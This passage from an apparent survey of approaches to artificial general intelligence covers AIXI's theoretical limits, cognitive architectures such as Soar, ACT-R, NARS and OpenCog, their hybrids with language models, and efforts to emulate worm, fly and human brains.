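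Suppose the best possible future is worth 1 and the hell program has a hundred times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Disobeying the fixed policy is then worth at most 1/101, or just under 0.01, so the agent will obey as long as it expects obedience to bring more than 0.01. If the task is to predict a string of bits and the policy gets only every third one right, AIXI will still follow it and do worse than someone guessing at random.

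Leike and Hutter drew several damaging conclusions:

- An AIXI built with the wrong language can score close to the minimum on the Legg-Hutter measure.
- With a suitable language for the measure itself, almost any behaviour can score close to the maximum, including doing nothing.
- Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This turns out to be true of every agent, because for any agent there is some environment that rewards its choices and punishes the alternatives.

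"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concluded that there was no longer any worthwhile proof of AIXI's optimality that did not depend on the choice of programming language. This was a large retreat from Hutter's 2012 claim that AIXI was "completely and essentially uniquely defined".

It isn't easy to say what is wrong with such a perverse language, even if nobody would choose it. In the example with a weight of a hundred to one, an ordinary program needs only 7 extra bits to run in it. Leike and Hutter called the language unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Averaging over all languages doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide how much each language counts. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that such an average gives the same range of possible starting weights as before, as long as it includes every universal machine.

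AIXI explores too little to correct a bad start. Researchers can add exploration, and one such agent, BayesExp, approaches the best possible average performance whatever the language. To do so, it has to try actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. That may be acceptable in Pac-Man, but it would be a bad way for a powerful machine to learn about the real world.

### An agent outside its own world

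AIXI acts as if it were outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running his mind. A real machine is part of the world, so people can switch it off, and its own actions can damage the computer it runs on. AIXI can't represent this accurately. Its hypotheses are all programs that a computer could run, and AIXI isn't such a program, so it can't correctly model itself or another AIXI.

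The simplest repair is to have the agent explain its own actions by the same laws as everything else. Wyeth and Hutter analysed this version, which they call joint AIXI. For some sequences of actions, it never learns to predict a world that just copies each action back, a pattern a person would easily spot. With a correction that makes its probabilities add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment. An adversary might pick the sequences that prevent learning, but nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one by itself.

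Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach that MIRI's researchers developed in 2015, which uses reflective oracles. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. They put an agent and its environment on the same level, so the agent's hypotheses can include agents like itself. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extended an earlier proof that a computer can approach such a device's answers step by step. The oracles are therefore less fanciful than they sound, though they remain impractical.

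A group mostly at Google has used them to study how such agents would treat one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Its main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated than if both betrayed. Under standard game theory, even two identical copies of one program should betray each other. An agent that predicts itself can infer that its copy will make the same choice, so it cooperates.

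Solomonoff's weighting encourages this kind of reasoning. A world with two similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated agents, because much of the description applies to both, so the agent expects others to resemble it. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence about someone else's. Meulemans and colleagues think it is rational for agents that are part of the world they predict. They suggest that their theory fits current AI agents, whose underlying models also predict actions and observations together.

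### Where the theory stands in 2026

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, brought the theory closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. Many practical programs have no model of the world and learn only which actions tend to bring reward, but every agent that researchers had previously proved optimal in general environments had such a model. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, predicts how much reward will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. They proved that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best performance still achievable from its current situation, provided that its hypotheses include a correct account of its own future rewards. The proof does not limit how long this takes, and an agent that had already ruined its prospects could still meet the standard.

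*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also extends AIXI. It replaces the agent's reward with a more general utility function, partly because designers who want a machine to serve people may need to specify its goals themselves. The agent still judges outcomes by its history of actions and observations. This leaves Soares's diamond problem unsolved, because the agent's sensors may report diamonds when there are none.

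Legg and Hutter are both now at Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI*, which they wrote with Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), treats the theory as a description of the upper limit of machine intelligence. It discusses several routes towards that limit, including larger versions of AGI, new AI methods, big collectives of agents, and AI that improves itself. This is a more modest role for the theory than Hutter wanted in 2012, when he proposed that practical programs aim for AIXI directly.

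Solomonoff's half of the theory has recently been used to try to explain why neural networks do well on examples they haven't seen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves that an idealised form of his method can do worse than another predictor only to the extent that the other had information about the data built in, and proposes this as a basis for the explanation. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is more sceptical. He contrasts the claim that there is a universal starting point for learning with the usual view among Bayesian philosophers that any conclusion from evidence depends on prior assumptions. Leike and Hutter's result supports the philosophers in the case of AIXI, because the choice of programming language is such an assumption.

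## Designs modelled on the human mind

The theory behind AIXI starts from perfect behaviour and ignores how much computation it would take. Other researchers started from people, who cope with a wide range of tasks despite slow brains and unreliable memories. They asked which parts a mind needs, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and how those parts should work together, without trying to copy the brain's neurons.

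A cognitive architecture is a design of this kind, written as software. It stays the same from task to task, and only the knowledge inside it changes. In *Soar* (1986), Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom described their ultimate aim as a foundation for "a system capable of general intelligent behavior". The field grew, and *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) covered more than 80 architectures.

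### A decision in Soar

Soar dates from the early 1980s and is one of the two most widely used architectures. Its designers' main hypothesis is that all deliberate behaviour consists of choosing and applying operators. An operator is anything that changes the situation, from moving a robot's arm to adding two numbers.

Soar's manual explains this with a toy problem. Blocks A, B and C are on a table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. One decision goes like this:

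1. Soar keeps a description of the current situation in its working memory, as small facts such as "A is on the table" and "nothing is on top of B".
2. Its long-term knowledge of what to do consists of if-then rules. All the rules whose conditions match working memory fire at once. Here they propose six operators, one for each way of putting one block on another.
3. Other rules compare the proposals and add preferences, for example that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject one.
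4. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects one operator. Further rules then carry it out by changing the facts in working memory.

In the manual's program, the preferences mark all six moves as equally good, so Soar picks one at random. Without those preferences, it would have no basis for choosing and would reach an impasse. Soar responds by opening a substate, a separate workspace where it works out what to do using the same cycle of proposing, choosing and applying. It also opens a substate when no rule proposes anything, or when no rule directly carries out the operator it has selected, such as fetching an object.

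In the substate, Soar can simulate each of the six moves and evaluate the result. Putting B on C leaves the tower one move from completion, and every other move leaves it at least two moves away. Soar therefore adds a preference for putting B on C, which settles the original choice, and deletes the substate.

Soar then learns from the episode by a process called chunking. It traces back through the rules that produced the new preference and finds which facts about the original situation they relied on. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the preference becomes its action. Roughly, if B and C are both clear, C is on the table and moving B onto C is one of the proposals, the rule makes Soar prefer that move. The next time these conditions hold, the rule supplies the preference directly, so Soar avoids the impasse and doesn't need to search.

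This neatly explains how slow reasoning turns into quick habit. But people had to write the rules that propose moves and predict their results, so Soar learned which move to prefer and did not have to learn what moving a block does. The manual states that the architecture can't solve any problem until someone adds knowledge to it.

### ACT-R, LIDA and Sigma

ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is the other widely used architecture. Its main purpose is to model people, whereas Soar's is to build capable agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains how this affects the design. Soar's working memory can grow without limit, but ACT-R's is a fixed set of slots called buffers, each holding one item. ACT-R also fires one rule at a time, choosing between matching rules partly by their utility, an estimate of how worthwhile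 each has been. It recalls a fact more easily if it has used that fact often or recently. These restrictions are inconvenient for engineers, but they let researchers predict how long people will take to do a task and what they will forget.

LIDA is built around attention. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes how LIDA's many small processes form coalitions that compete for a limited workspace. LIDA broadcasts the winning coalition's content to its memory and action systems, and the outcome affects what enters the workspace next. Sigma, a later project of Rosenbloom's, is meant to do everything with one mathematical structure, the factor graph, which represents both rules and probabilities. A factor graph is a network that splits a large calculation into small linked ones, which pass their results to one another as messages.

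In 2017, Laird, Rosenbloom and the ACT-R researcher Christian Lebiere published an outline, now known as the Common Model of Cognition, of what their three architectures had in common. Their agreement is some, but not strong, evidence that the outline is right, because Rosenbloom helped create both Soar and Sigma.

### Reasoning with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) uses a single method of reasoning for everything, including learning, planning and remembering. *A Logical Model of Intelligence* (Wang, 2025) defines intelligence as adapting to one's surroundings with insufficient knowledge and resources. Unlike AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, NARS is designed on the assumption that it will always lack time and information, so all its beliefs are open to revision.

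Each belief has two numbers attached. Frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and confidence depends on how much evidence there is. Temple University's *Evidence and Uncertainty*, a set of notes on NARS, gives the formulas:

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w} \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

Here $w$ is the total amount of evidence, $w^+$ is the part that supports the belief, and $k$ is a constant, usually 1. If 9 of 10 observed swans are white, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/(10+1), or about 0.91. NARS takes in a new observation by adding it to the totals:

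| Swans observed | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 white out of 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| The next one is white: 10 out of 11 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| The next one is black: 9 out of 11 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 900 white out of 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| The next one is black: 900 out of 1,001 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

Confidence rises even when the new swan is black, because it measures how settled the frequency is, not how likely the belief is to be true. After one more swan, the frequency in the first row must lie between 9/11 and 10/11. The width of that range, 1/11, is 1 minus the confidence. Confidence also depends on the choice of $k$. According to Wang's *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993), an early version of NARS used $k = 2$, which would make the confidence in the first row 0.83.

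When NARS has to act, it combines the frequency $f$ and the confidence $c$ into one number, called expectation, which is $c(f - ½) + ½$. For 9 white swans out of 10, this is 0.86. For one white swan out of one, it is 0.75, because the perfect frequency rests on a single swan. This is a sensible way to avoid being misled by early luck.

NARS can also draw conclusions that don't follow with certainty. *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) solving the Facebook AI Research bAbI tasks* (Hammer, 2015) gives an example in which the system learns that Lily is a swan, that Lily is white and that Greg is a swan. Asked about Greg's colour, it answers white, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of only 0.33.

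NARS handles the shortage of time by giving every question, goal and belief a priority. It uses these priorities to choose what to work on at each step and keeps adjusting them, so some lines of thought get much more time than others. A new task can arrive at any moment. NARS can give the best answer it has found so far and replace it later if it finds a better one. As a result of this design, it may fail to find an answer even when one follows from its existing beliefs.

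### OpenCog and cognitive synergy

Unlike Wang, Ben Goertzel combined many methods in one system. He and his colleagues launched OpenCog as an open-source project in 2008 and set out a full design for a mind, CogPrime, in a two-volume book in 2014. At its centre is the Atomspace, which *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021) describes as a network of nodes and links labelled with types and other information. All the methods read from this shared store and write their results back to it.

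One of them, probabilistic logic networks (PLN), reasons from uncertain facts using a pair of numbers much like those in NARS. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) found that the product of the two numbers is often similar in both systems when the background probabilities are very uncertain. Another method, MOSES, evolves small programs by changing them at random and keeping those that work best. An attention system raises the importance of items that have recently been useful, so the other methods process those first.

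Suppose a simulated dog has to learn to fetch a ball. MOSES could try thousands of small programs for moving its legs and mouth, most of them useless. PLN could rule out many of these in advance, using the stored fact that the dog can't pick up a ball it hasn't reached. The attention system could give facts about balls priority over irrelevant ones, such as facts about the weather. Goertzel called this cognitive synergy, meaning that the methods help each other when they get stuck and together achieve much more than they would separately.

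Goertzel also drew a conclusion that is more open to question. He reasoned that if the benefits appear only once most of the parts are working together, a half-built system may perform no better than a simple narrow program, and its poor results are little guide to the finished design. He therefore concluded in his 2014 survey that tests of partial progress towards AGI were "controversial and problematic", though it might be fairly easy to recognise AGI once it was finished.

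A half-built CogPrime could perform poorly even if the design is sound, since a machine missing a vital part often does nothing at all. But a half-built version of a bad design would also perform poorly, so weak results can't count in CogPrime's favour. The same argument can be used to excuse every disappointing result until the project is complete, so it gives outsiders no reason to keep funding the work.

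Synergy can be tested on a small scale, however, by running two methods separately and then together, on the same problem and with the same computing time, to see whether the combination does better than either alone. DeepMind did something like this with AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. One version judged positions with a neural network, another by playing out quick simulated games, and a third by both. The combined version won at least 95% of its games against the others, so synergy can occur between the parts of an AI system.

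OpenCog's own researchers, including Cosmo Harrigan and Goertzel, tried such a test in 2014, running PLN with the attention system on two standard reasoning problems. PLN performed adequately, but the attention system added little. They suggested that it would help more on versions with plenty of irrelevant information, which is reasonable, since the system is meant to filter such information out. The evidence for synergy in CogPrime was therefore still a prediction about harder problems. Nobody had built the whole design, so it could not be compared with its parts.

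### What they had shown by about 2016

Soar had the most impressive applications. TacAir-Soar, built between 1992 and 1997, controlled simulated military aircraft in large training exercises. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) reports that it and a companion system for helicopters could fly all the US tactical air missions. They could change plans in flight and communicate in standard military language. TacAir-Soar now has more than 8,000 rules. Programmers had to work out what the pilots needed to know.

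Rosie, a Soar agent begun in 2011, needs less programming for each new task because a person teaches it in restricted English. For a game, the teacher explains the goal, the legal moves and the meaning of any special words, such as "captured", and Rosie can generalise from a single lesson. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe and Sudoku, as well as errands for a mobile robot. These tasks vary widely, but a person can define each of them in a few precise instructions.

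After 40 years of work on Soar, Laird rated it on 15 capabilities, giving it eight marks of "yes", five of "partial" and two of "no". The two "no" marks were for a sense of self and for common-sense knowledge. He lowered Newell's 1990 mark for learning from "yes" to "partial". He added that a harsher judge might lower many of the "yes" marks too, because showing a capability in a few tasks doesn't prove that it will work in all of them. To him, the most important missing capability was an agent's ability to build itself up from some basic knowledge. Rosie gets stuck without close human guidance because it can't learn new abstract concepts on its own.

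ACT-R's results were mostly about people, with models that reproduced how long people took over many laboratory tasks and the mistakes they made. Anderson's theory also led to software that teaches algebra by tracking which rules a student has mastered. In a large American trial published in 2014, the software made no significant difference in its first year, but in the second it raised high-school students' scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. These results are good evidence for ACT-R as a theory of how people learn skills, but little evidence of whether the architecture could become an AGI. LIDA and Sigma had produced mainly small demonstrations, and neither had measured results on a broad range of tasks.

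In 2015 Patrick Hammer applied NARS to bAbI, a set of 20 types of simple question that Facebook's researchers had proposed as a minimum requirement for a general AI system. It handled examples of every type, but he had picked the examples by hand, translated them into the system's formal language himself, and supplied background rules where it needed them. He gave no score on the thousands of test questions. Facebook's best neural network had answered an average of 93% correctly, after training on examples in which the sentences relevant to each answer were marked.

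One of Hammer's examples shows how hard it can be to say that NARS has failed. Daniel picks up a football, drops it, then takes some milk and an apple. When asked how many objects he is holding, NARS answers one. The right answer is two, but Hammer commented that one was fine for a system with limited knowledge and resources, since Daniel is holding at least one. By that standard, almost any wrong answer could be excused as the best available at the time.

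Proper measurements came later. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, compared a version of NARS with Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. Both played simple games ten times, with these average results at the end:

| Task | NARS | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
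| Pong, share of balls returned | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a "stop" action | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a grid, food collected | 91 | 87 |

NARS was clearly ahead only in the first version of Pong, where the command "left" kept the bat moving until the player stopped it. What happened next therefore depended on earlier actions that Q-learning's table didn't record. Hammer confirmed this by removing the "stop" action, after which the gap almost disappeared. This is a fair result for a general reasoning system, but the games were very easy. In Pong, the only input was whether the ball was to the left, to the right or straight ahead, while neural networks had been learning such games from the raw screen image for years.

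OpenCog had controlled virtual dogs that learned tricks by imitation, and its developers were also using it in conversational robots. These demonstrations showed that the software could run a character in real time, but they did not measure general ability.

By 2016, no one had shown that any of these designs could acquire broad knowledge by itself. The designs had separate mechanisms for planning, memory and learning, but people still had to supply much of the knowledge a system needed in each new domain.

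### Architectures in the age of language models

Most of these projects are still going. Wang includes ACT-R in his 2026 list of very active AGI projects, and published a second edition of his book on NARS's logic in 2025. His group now concentrates on how NARS controls its reasoning and communicates with the outside world. The theory is still changing, and *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) proposes an extension to deal with a paradox in how the system reasons about goals. Others are trying to make NARS easier to program. *DriftScript* (2026), for example, introduces a new language for writing its agents.

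*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a rewrite of OpenCog "from the ground up". The new version keeps the main ideas, including the Atomspace and CogPrime, but is meant to run on much larger networks of computers. Its programming language, MeTTa, stores programs in the Atomspace alongside everything else, so programs can inspect and rewrite one another. The developers hope this will eventually let the system improve itself. Goertzel and his co-authors predicted that designs centred on language models would be too simple to reach human-level AGI. Hyperon itself was still a development plan, with early demonstrations listed as possibilities, so the case for it rested on its design rather than on results. The developers released an early version in 2024.

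Other researchers have combined the two approaches. Language models have learned from text a vast amount of the common-sense knowledge that Laird said Soar lacked, and an architecture can provide lasting memory and rule-based reasoning that people can follow. Laird's group was already working on this in 2022, when Kirk, Wray and colleagues studied, in *Improving Language Model Prompting in Support of Semi-autonomous Task Learning*, how an agent could ask a language model for help in learning a task. *NL2GenSym* (2025) has language models write Soar's rules from descriptions in ordinary language. The LLM-ACTR system does the reverse, training a language model on records of ACT-R's decisions.

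NARS has a similar hybrid. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a way to translate ordinary sentences into programs that NARS can run, and a set of problems for testing such translations. The set includes only problems that NARS answered correctly when it ran the translated version, so it can measure how well a model translates into the language of NARS, but not how often NARS reasons correctly.

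More commonly, designers put a language model at the centre and build memory and control around it. CoALA, an influential outline from 2023, borrowed its division of memory from architectures like Soar. An agent of this kind has a working memory for the current task and long-term stores for facts, experiences and skills, and the model decides what to do next. Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures with eight general frameworks for running such agents and 42 more specialised systems. They found that modern agents had reproduced many of the old mechanisms, including learning reusable skills and recovering from failures, though often with no sign that their designers had borrowed them. Fan and Lan scored the systems by their own provisional judgement, and nobody had independently checked the scores.

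A good structure can greatly improve a model's results. *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 solved 4% of number puzzles when it wrote out one line of reasoning, and 74% when a program had it propose several steps, judge them and go back from dead ends. The second method is close to what Soar does in a substate, except that nobody had to write rules for the puzzle.

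Qureshi and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not lead to AGI, because they lack causal reasoning, lasting memory and goals. Models have since done research mathematics, which makes the point about causal reasoning hard to defend as a general claim. Memory is a better argument for cognitive architectures, since most agents still keep their long-term records in software outside the model. But most of the generality in hybrid systems comes from the language model, which can discuss almost any subject without the surrounding software. Soar still needs someone to supply its knowledge when it has no language model.

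Fan and Lan identified five combinations of old mechanisms that they could not find in any modern agent. One is Soar's full response to an impasse, in which the system recognises what kind of knowledge is missing, works on the problem in a separate space and turns the solution into a permanent rule. Each of these pieces exists separately in modern agents. Fan and Lan propose experiments to test whether combining them would make an agent more capable, which is not yet known.

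## Simulating and imitating the brain

Soar and similar designs do not model the brain's neurons. Other researchers in the mid-2010s thought neurons were the right place to start. Some wanted to copy a particular brain in enough detail that the copy would behave like the original, an approach called whole brain emulation. Others wanted to find the principles that make brains work and use them in new programs.

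Emulation is attractive because it might not need a theory of intelligence. Researchers would have to know how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, but not why billions of them together can do algebra. If it worked, it would produce AGI without the philosophical breakthrough that Deutsch thought had to come first. AI researchers disagreed about how much emulation would contribute.

### The plan for emulating a brain

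*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out a detailed plan after a workshop in Oxford the year before. It distinguished a simulation, which only has to produce the same outward results as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

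The plan has four steps:

1. **Scan the brain.** Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. The workshop's participants thought the images would have to show details 5 nanometres across, because the thinnest nerve fibres are only about 50 nanometres wide.
2. **Interpret the scan.** Software traces the branches of every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. It also has to work out each cell's type and the strength of each synapse from its appearance.
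3. **Simulate the neurons.** A computer uses this information to calculate how the state of every neuron and synapse changes from moment to moment.
4. **Give it a body.** The emulation needs senses, muscles and surroundings, which can all be simulated. Sandberg and Bostrom didn't expect this to be a major obstacle.

The plan depends on scale separation, the assumption that below some level of detail, the small parts affect the whole only in ways that a simpler description can capture. Computers have this property, so a programmer can emulate an old games console by reproducing what happens to its bits, without simulating the electric currents in its chips. In turbulent water, by contrast, tiny eddies can change the whole flow. If the brain also lacked scale separation, emulation would be infeasible.

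Nobody knew what the right level was, and it makes an enormous difference to the computing power needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what a human brain would take at each level, and when a computer costing $1 million could run it in real time:

| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Year, optimistic to cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
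| Spiking neurons | Which neurons fire, and how strongly they connect | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Metabolism | Also the concentrations of many chemicals | 1 million | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Single molecules | The position and speed of every molecule | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants chose one of the first three levels, which span a factor of ten million in speed. The first row also seems to contain an error. A quadrillion (10¹⁵) connections, with ten operations for each and a thousand updates per second, come to 10¹⁹ operations per second, not 10¹⁸. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a factor of ten adds only about five years.

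Their cautious forecast for hardware has held up well. It implied that a $1 billion computer would reach 10¹⁸ operations per second in about 2023. The American supercomputer Frontier did so in 2022 and cost about $600 million. The other steps have been much harder.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to simulate rodent brain tissue in detail. In 2009 he told an audience that it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) presented the project's best-known result, a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. The model had about 31,000 neurons of 207 types, with some 8 million connections made up of 37 million synapses.

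To get these connections, they filled the volume with digital neurons based on a limited set of measurements, then placed synapses in realistic numbers where the neurons' branches overlapped. They did not scan a piece of brain. The model reproduced the results of a range of experiments on living animals and on tissue in a dish, without being tuned to fit them. It also switched sharply between a state in which the neurons fired together and one in which they fired independently.

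This was good evidence that general rules can fill in many of the missing measurements. But the model represented typical rat tissue, not the brain of any particular rat. It also had no body and performed no task, so its success provided little evidence about intelligence.

Markram also led the Human Brain Project, which the European Commission chose in 2013 as one of two flagship research programmes. Its planned budget was about €1.2 billion over ten years, and simulating the human brain was a central goal. In July 2014, neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the project, which more than 800 people eventually signed. The project's leaders had just removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from its core programme. The signatories called the project too narrow and criticised its management, and many critics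 thought it was far too early to simulate a whole brain.

A mediation committee largely agreed with them in March 2015. The project replaced its three-man leadership, which included Markram, and turned towards brain atlases, databases and computing tools for other researchers. It ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million. It produced a widely used set of research tools called EBRAINS, but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

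The dispute was partly about money and control, so it doesn't show that emulation is impossible. But the critics seem to have been right about the timing. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* names experimental data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

### Why a wiring diagram did not produce a working worm

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. Biologists published a wiring diagram of its nervous system in 1986, and in 2011 a group of volunteers and scientists began OpenWorm, a project to simulate the whole animal. With so few neurons, already mapped, the worm seemed the most promising animal to emulate. OpenWorm has produced a simulated body that can crawl, but signals in the model pass only from the neurons to the muscles. The simulated worm can't sense its surroundings, so it can't look for food or learn.

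Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the wiring diagram left out most of what a simulation needs. It showed which neurons connect, but not how strongly or quickly one affects another. Researchers had measured the electrical properties of very few of the worm's cells, and OpenWorm's developers had to estimate many values from other species. Recording the neurons of a live worm was also difficult because its brain bends and stretches as it moves.

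Some signals don't follow the wiring, because worm neurons also release chemical messengers that drift to cells they have no synapse with. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those predicted from the wiring diagram.

OpenWorm's difficulties are strong evidence that a wiring diagram isn't enough. They are weaker evidence against emulation, because Sandberg and Bostrom had asked for much more than a wiring diagram and had pointed out in 2008 that detailed electrical measurements of the worm were missing.

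Newer models do better. BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons, with synapses adjusted until the activity matched recordings from real worms. The simulated worm's senses influence its movements, so it can zigzag towards food, but it has no other behaviour. Simeon and colleagues instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worms' neural activity. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds, and the researchers estimated that extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

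### Borrowing the brain's principles

Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo published in 2012, was built from simulated neurons but wasn't a copy of any brain. It had 2.5 million of them, about 80 times as many as the Blue Brain model, though each was much simpler. It looked at images of 28 by 28 pixels and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. It could do eight tasks:

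- copy a handwritten digit
- recognise a digit
- learn by trial and error which of three choices paid best
- repeat a list from memory
- count
- answer questions about a list
- work out a rule for changing a list from a few examples
- complete a pattern like those in intelligence tests

Spaun did all eight tasks with one model, switching when it saw a symbol for the next task. It recognised 94% of handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. But Eliasmith's group had decided what each part of the model should compute, then calculated the connections that would make the neurons compute it. Spaun therefore showed that brain-like neurons can carry out a designer's plan for several kinds of thinking. It couldn't learn a completely new task, though a second version in 2018, with 6.6 million neurons, could follow some instructions for new tasks.

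Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta in 2005 to work on a theory he called hierarchical temporal memory. He believed that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses much the same circuit everywhere, and that this circuit learns sequences and predicts what comes next.

A typical version of Numenta's program has 2,048 columns of 32 cells each, and any input activates about 40 columns. Suppose it has learned two tunes, A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. The note A primes certain cells in the columns for B. If B comes next, those cells fire first and stop their neighbours from firing. When B follows X, different cells in the same columns fire. The program therefore represents the same note differently depending on what came before, and the difference carries over to C, so it can predict D in the first tune and Y in the second. Using only 40 columns at a time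 also makes inputs hard to confuse, since two random patterns share fewer than one column on average (40 × 40 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.8).

The program learns continuously, without a separate training phase. Numenta used it to spot unusual patterns in data such as server activity, and in 2016 its researchers reported that it predicted demand for New York taxis about as well as a standard neural network. But it never came close to matching deep learning on images or language, so Hawkins's theory may describe something real about the cortex without being enough for general intelligence. In 2024 Numenta started the Thousand Brains Project, an open-source effort based on his later ideas about how the cortex learns by moving and sensing.

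The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese nonprofit, wanted to copy the brain's overall layout. Its chairman, Hiroshi Yamakawa, described the plan in the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Engineers would build a machine learning module for each part of the brain and connect the modules roughly as the brain connects those parts. He thought deep learning could already partly explain about half of the neocortex's neurons. On average, people involved in the initiative expected human-level AGI in 2030. Its researchers later worked on a standard description of what each brain region does that programmers could build from.

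Yamakawa also thought that a machine designed this way would more easily share people's values and communicate with them. That is plausible, but a brain-like layout wouldn't guarantee shared values, because people with ordinary brains can have terrible ones. An emulation of a particular person would be more likely to have human values, though they would be that person's values.

### The fly and the mouse

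Researchers have since mapped much larger nervous systems. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the complete brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. Another map, covering a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, has 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (September 2026).

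Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the female map into a simulation of more than 127,000 neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The researchers took the connections from the map and used predictions of each neuron's chemical signal to determine whether it excites or inhibits others. They tuned only one number, the strength of each synapse, which was the same throughout the brain. In the simulation, activating the neurons that detect sugar also activated those that extend the fly's mouthparts. Of the 164 predictions the researchers could check against experiments, 91% were correct.

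This result is much better than expected from the worm's history. But the tests were mostly of feeding and grooming, which biologists already understood well, and the model leaves out learning, hunger and most chemical signals.

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body, and a video of the virtual fly walking, grooming and eating spread widely. Eon's chief executive wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly", according to preservinghope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Every 15 milliseconds, the program sends sensory input to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to the body. Those few neurons set the fly's speed and direction, but separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, move its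 legs. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the movement. The model of the fly's vision has almost no influence on what it does.

The demonstration therefore shows that a brain model can steer a body, but not that the wiring produces all the behaviour in the video. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, responded with *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, which calls for careful definitions and tests of success.

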